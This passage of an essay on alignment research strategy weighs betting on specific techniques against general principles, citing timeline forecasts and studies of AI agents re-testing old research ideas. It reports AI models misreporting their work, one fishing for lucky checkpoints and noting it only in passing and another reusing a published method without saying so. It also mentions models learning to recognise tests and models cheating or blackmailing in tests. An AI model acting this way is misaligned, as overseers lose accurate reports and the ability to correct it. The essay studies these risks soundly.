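This bet depends on the chance that current methods last until AI is powerful enough for alignment failures to be disastrous. If new methods have a 15% chance of replacing the current ones each year, the chance that the current ones are still in use is 85% after one year, 44% after five and 20% after ten. It drops below 40% after about 5.6 years, so in this example the specific technique is the better bet if AI becomes that powerful sooner.

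In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They also think companies are not on track to align such a system, and call for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

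On that timescale, most comebacks in machine learning would have been too late. Rectified units took about four decades to become standard in deep learning, and reinforcement learning researchers neglected neural networks for more than a decade. Monitoring of written reasoning returned within about a year, but few techniques have come back that fast.

However, calendar time may be the wrong measure. If AI doubles the pace of research, each year brings two years' worth of changes, and the yearly chance of replacement in the example rises from 15% to about 28%. Old methods could also return sooner.

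The forecasts have moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in Lifland and Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Less than three months before the November update, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's estimate at less than 4%.

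A researcher who thinks waits of one year and ten years are equally likely would average 85% and 20%, which makes p about 52%. The specific technique is then worth 5.2 and the general principle 4. So a researcher who only half believes the short forecasts should still slightly favour current methods.

### Research agents and cheap re-tests

Old ideas are easier to bring back if AI can test them. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra to modify a program that trains a small language model. Each search had one of nine targets, such as fewer weights or less memory, and had to keep the model's prediction error below a limit. Each search could run up to 100 ten-minute experiments, or about 17 hours of training on one graphics processor.

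The searches produced 32 findings, many of which resemble published ideas. When the target was fewer weights, agents came up with a looped transformer that learned a separate strength for each pass through the shared block. The best program for that target had 13.2 million weights instead of 50.3 million. The agents may have remembered some of these ideas from their training, but that would be no disadvantage for re-testing old techniques.

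Chen and colleagues then retrained six of the winning programs for an hour. Several stayed ahead of the original program for more than 40 minutes, but all six finished behind it. The searches had tuned them for short runs, and at least two had almost stopped learning within half an hour. A new search, which could combine and adapt the ideas and trained programs for up to an hour, found one that beat the original, with 0.911 bits per byte against 0.930. The ideas therefore carried over to longer training better than the exact programs did.

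In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) set a harder task. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none of it. Both models repeated nearly identical runs and benefited from lucky results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

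The follow-up tests are more relevant to old techniques because they used models that had probably been trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly reimplementing the published method, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several negative experiments. Neither model matched the original result. If this had been an obscure method from 2015, a researcher relying on Fable 5.1's attempt might have concluded that the field had been right to abandon it.

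Re-tests by people with AI help are a safer option for now, and they are getting faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The study was a pilot with one task, speeding up a training script. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when given Epoch's real work. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast, so these limits may not last.

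If agents become reliable, paying to keep old techniques usable will make less sense. Suppose there is a 30% chance that current methods don't last, and agents can rebuild an old technique so quickly that having kept it usable would gain only 1 instead of 4 in that case. Upkeep would then be worth 0.3 on average but cost 0.5, so it would be better to save the code, data and negative results, and let agents rebuild the technique if anyone needs it.

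### Where the analogy with capabilities fails

The agents in *Auto-Research Arena* could tell whether an old idea worked, because prediction error is easy to measure. Alignment researchers have no measure as good. If someone had used Anthropic's tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare alignment techniques, a technique that taught the model to recognise tests would have looked like a complete success. When researchers wrongly abandon a capability technique, a higher score can eventually reveal the mistake. Without a reliable score, they might leave a working alignment technique abandoned or keep using one that doesn't work. An agent that exaggerates its results would make this problem worse, particularly if its own alignment is in doubt.

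Commercial rewards also did much to keep capabilities techniques in use. Widrow and Hoff's learning rule survived the 1970s in communications equipment, and banks had good reason to keep convolutional networks running through the 1990s. RLHF has had similar commercial support, and linear probes have begun to get it as a way of detecting misuse. Assistance games have no commercial users. An alignment technique that would matter only for much more capable systems needs funding before it becomes useful.

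The largest difference is in the cost of being wrong. Neural network researchers went from the 1960s to the 1980s without a widely known way to train hidden layers, and the delay cost them time and funding. A highly capable AI system with the wrong goals might do irreversible harm or prevent people from correcting it. In that case the specific technique in the bet is worth less than 0 when it fails. If the loss is L, it beats the general principle only when

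10p − L(1 − p) > 4, or p > (4 + L)/(10 + L).

With a loss of 20, p has to be above 80% instead of 40%, assuming the general principle would have prevented the loss. If the principle never becomes a working method, the loss happens either way, and the threshold stays at 40%.

The calculation also assumes that developers discover the failure too late. So far, when a model has cheated or blackmailed someone in a test, its developers have usually been able to change the training and try again. A technique that reliably detects when another has stopped working could therefore be worth backing even if it does nothing to align models.
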